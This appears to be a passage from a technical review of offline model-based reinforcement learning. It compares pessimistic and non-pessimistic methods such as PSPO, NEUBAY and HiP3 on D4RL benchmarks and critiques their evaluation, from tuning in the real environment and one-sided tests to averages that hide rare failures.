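On the D4RL robots, a small penalty barely changed the average score, and elsewhere every penalty lowered it. But the test favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. Despite these averages, the penalty greatly improved scores on some datasets. With the right weight, the score on Hopper's medium dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and on its random dataset from 24.5 to 48.2. Using the best weight on just these two datasets would raise the D4RL average from 80.1 to about 86.4, above that of the best pessimistic method. But the right weight differed between datasets, and finding it required tests in the real environment.

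*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PSPO, which also has no uncertainty penalty. PSPO trains ten models and draws one for each simulated transition. A model gets more weight if its predictions are consistent with the agent's current value estimates. The weights don't measure how well a model fits the recorded transitions, so an overly optimistic value estimate could favour models whose predictions are also too optimistic. On HalfCheetah the weights were so uneven that PSPO effectively used only about one or two of the ten models.

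On 18 D4RL datasets, PSPO averaged 91.2, while the best pessimistic method compared averaged 88.2. PSPO scored highest on 13 of the datasets, but other methods did better on all three random datasets and two of the three expert datasets. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.06. The comparison also omits VIPO, a pessimistic method that averaged 83.6 on 12 datasets in Ni and colleagues' table. PSPO averages 84.0 on those 12, so it leads the best pessimistic method there by only 0.4 points.

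Lin and colleagues call PSPO free of pessimism, but the method penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Removing this penalty lowered the score on every dataset, by 5% to 79%. The penalty is a form of caution that needs no uncertainty estimate, and it probably explains the weak results on random data, where staying close to the recorded behaviour hurts performance.

PSPO's predicted returns were consistently higher than its real ones. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that the method isn't too pessimistic. But overestimating returns is the more dangerous kind of model bias for someone who uses the prediction to decide whether to deploy a policy, even if the policy performs well.

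### What an average score leaves out

All these scores are averages, which are poor measures of rare failures. A policy that scores 100 in 99 episodes and 0 in the hundredth averages 99, more than one that scores 95 every time. Ni and colleagues ran each trained policy for 20 episodes. A failure that occurs in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of not appearing in those 20, and a 30% chance of not appearing in any of the 120 episodes from all six training runs.

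Variation between training runs matters too, because an engineer usually deploys the result of a single run. On one Walker2D dataset, NEUBAY averaged a record 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0 between runs, while the previous best method averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A cautious engineer could reasonably prefer the older method. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

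The benchmarks show that pessimism isn't always necessary for a high average return, but they don't test whether it prevents rare but very bad outcomes, which is the usual reason for using it.

### Choosing the risk weight

An engineer who wants a penalty still has to choose its weight β. Xu and Mannor propose computing the whole frontier so that the decision-maker can pick a point on it instead of guessing a weight. The frontier shows the predicted trade-off and where the choice of policy changes. With A and B and a penalty on disagreement, for example, the engineer only needs to know whether β should be above or below 1/3. But both axes of the frontier are predictions, and neither the expected return nor the worst case is reliable if none of the plausible models resembles the real environment.

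Like Rigter and colleagues with 1R2R, Ni and colleagues tuned their settings for each dataset in the real environment. They suggest that future work could choose the settings by testing policies in the learned models instead. That would need no new data, but a policy that exploits an error shared by the models would pass the test.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes postponing the choice of β, which sets the level of caution. Its method, HiP3, is for agents that first learn from fixed data and then continue learning in the real environment. In one experiment, the most cautious policy did best when the real task matched the data, but the most optimistic one did best when gravity, friction, noise and rewards had changed, so no single β chosen in advance would have suited both cases.

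HiP3 therefore treats predicted reward and certainty as separate objectives and learns a set of policies that balance them differently. Training one policy for each of several weights could miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on the two objectives. Neither of the first two does as well as the third on both objectives, but the third is never chosen by weighted average, because its average is always 4 and one of the others always has at least 5. Xu and Mannor's weighted sums avoid this problem because their policies can randomise, and an even mixture of the first two policies scores 5 and 5. HiP3 avoids fixed weights by setting a target ratio between the objectives and improving both near that ratio. On four changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a version trained with five fixed weights.

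In the real environment, HiP3 first runs the policies and keeps the best few. At every step it picks one of these based on the current state and the rewards observed so far, and continues to train it. After 100,000 steps, the average score over 12 datasets was 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. MBPO, a model-based method that learned from scratch, had the next-highest averages in the main comparison, 71.9 and 59.4. On the changed tasks, HiP3 used its most-used policy only 42% of the time on average, so it kept switching between levels of caution.

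This is useful when mistakes do little harm. On a real machine, the first step would mean running even the most optimistic policies before anyone knows whether they are safe. HiP3 can also rank the policies from recorded data, which lowered the average on four tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4. HiP3 still needs real experience afterwards, and its performance drops at the start of that stage. According to the paper, if the model is badly biased, its balance between reward and certainty may also not match the one in the real environment.
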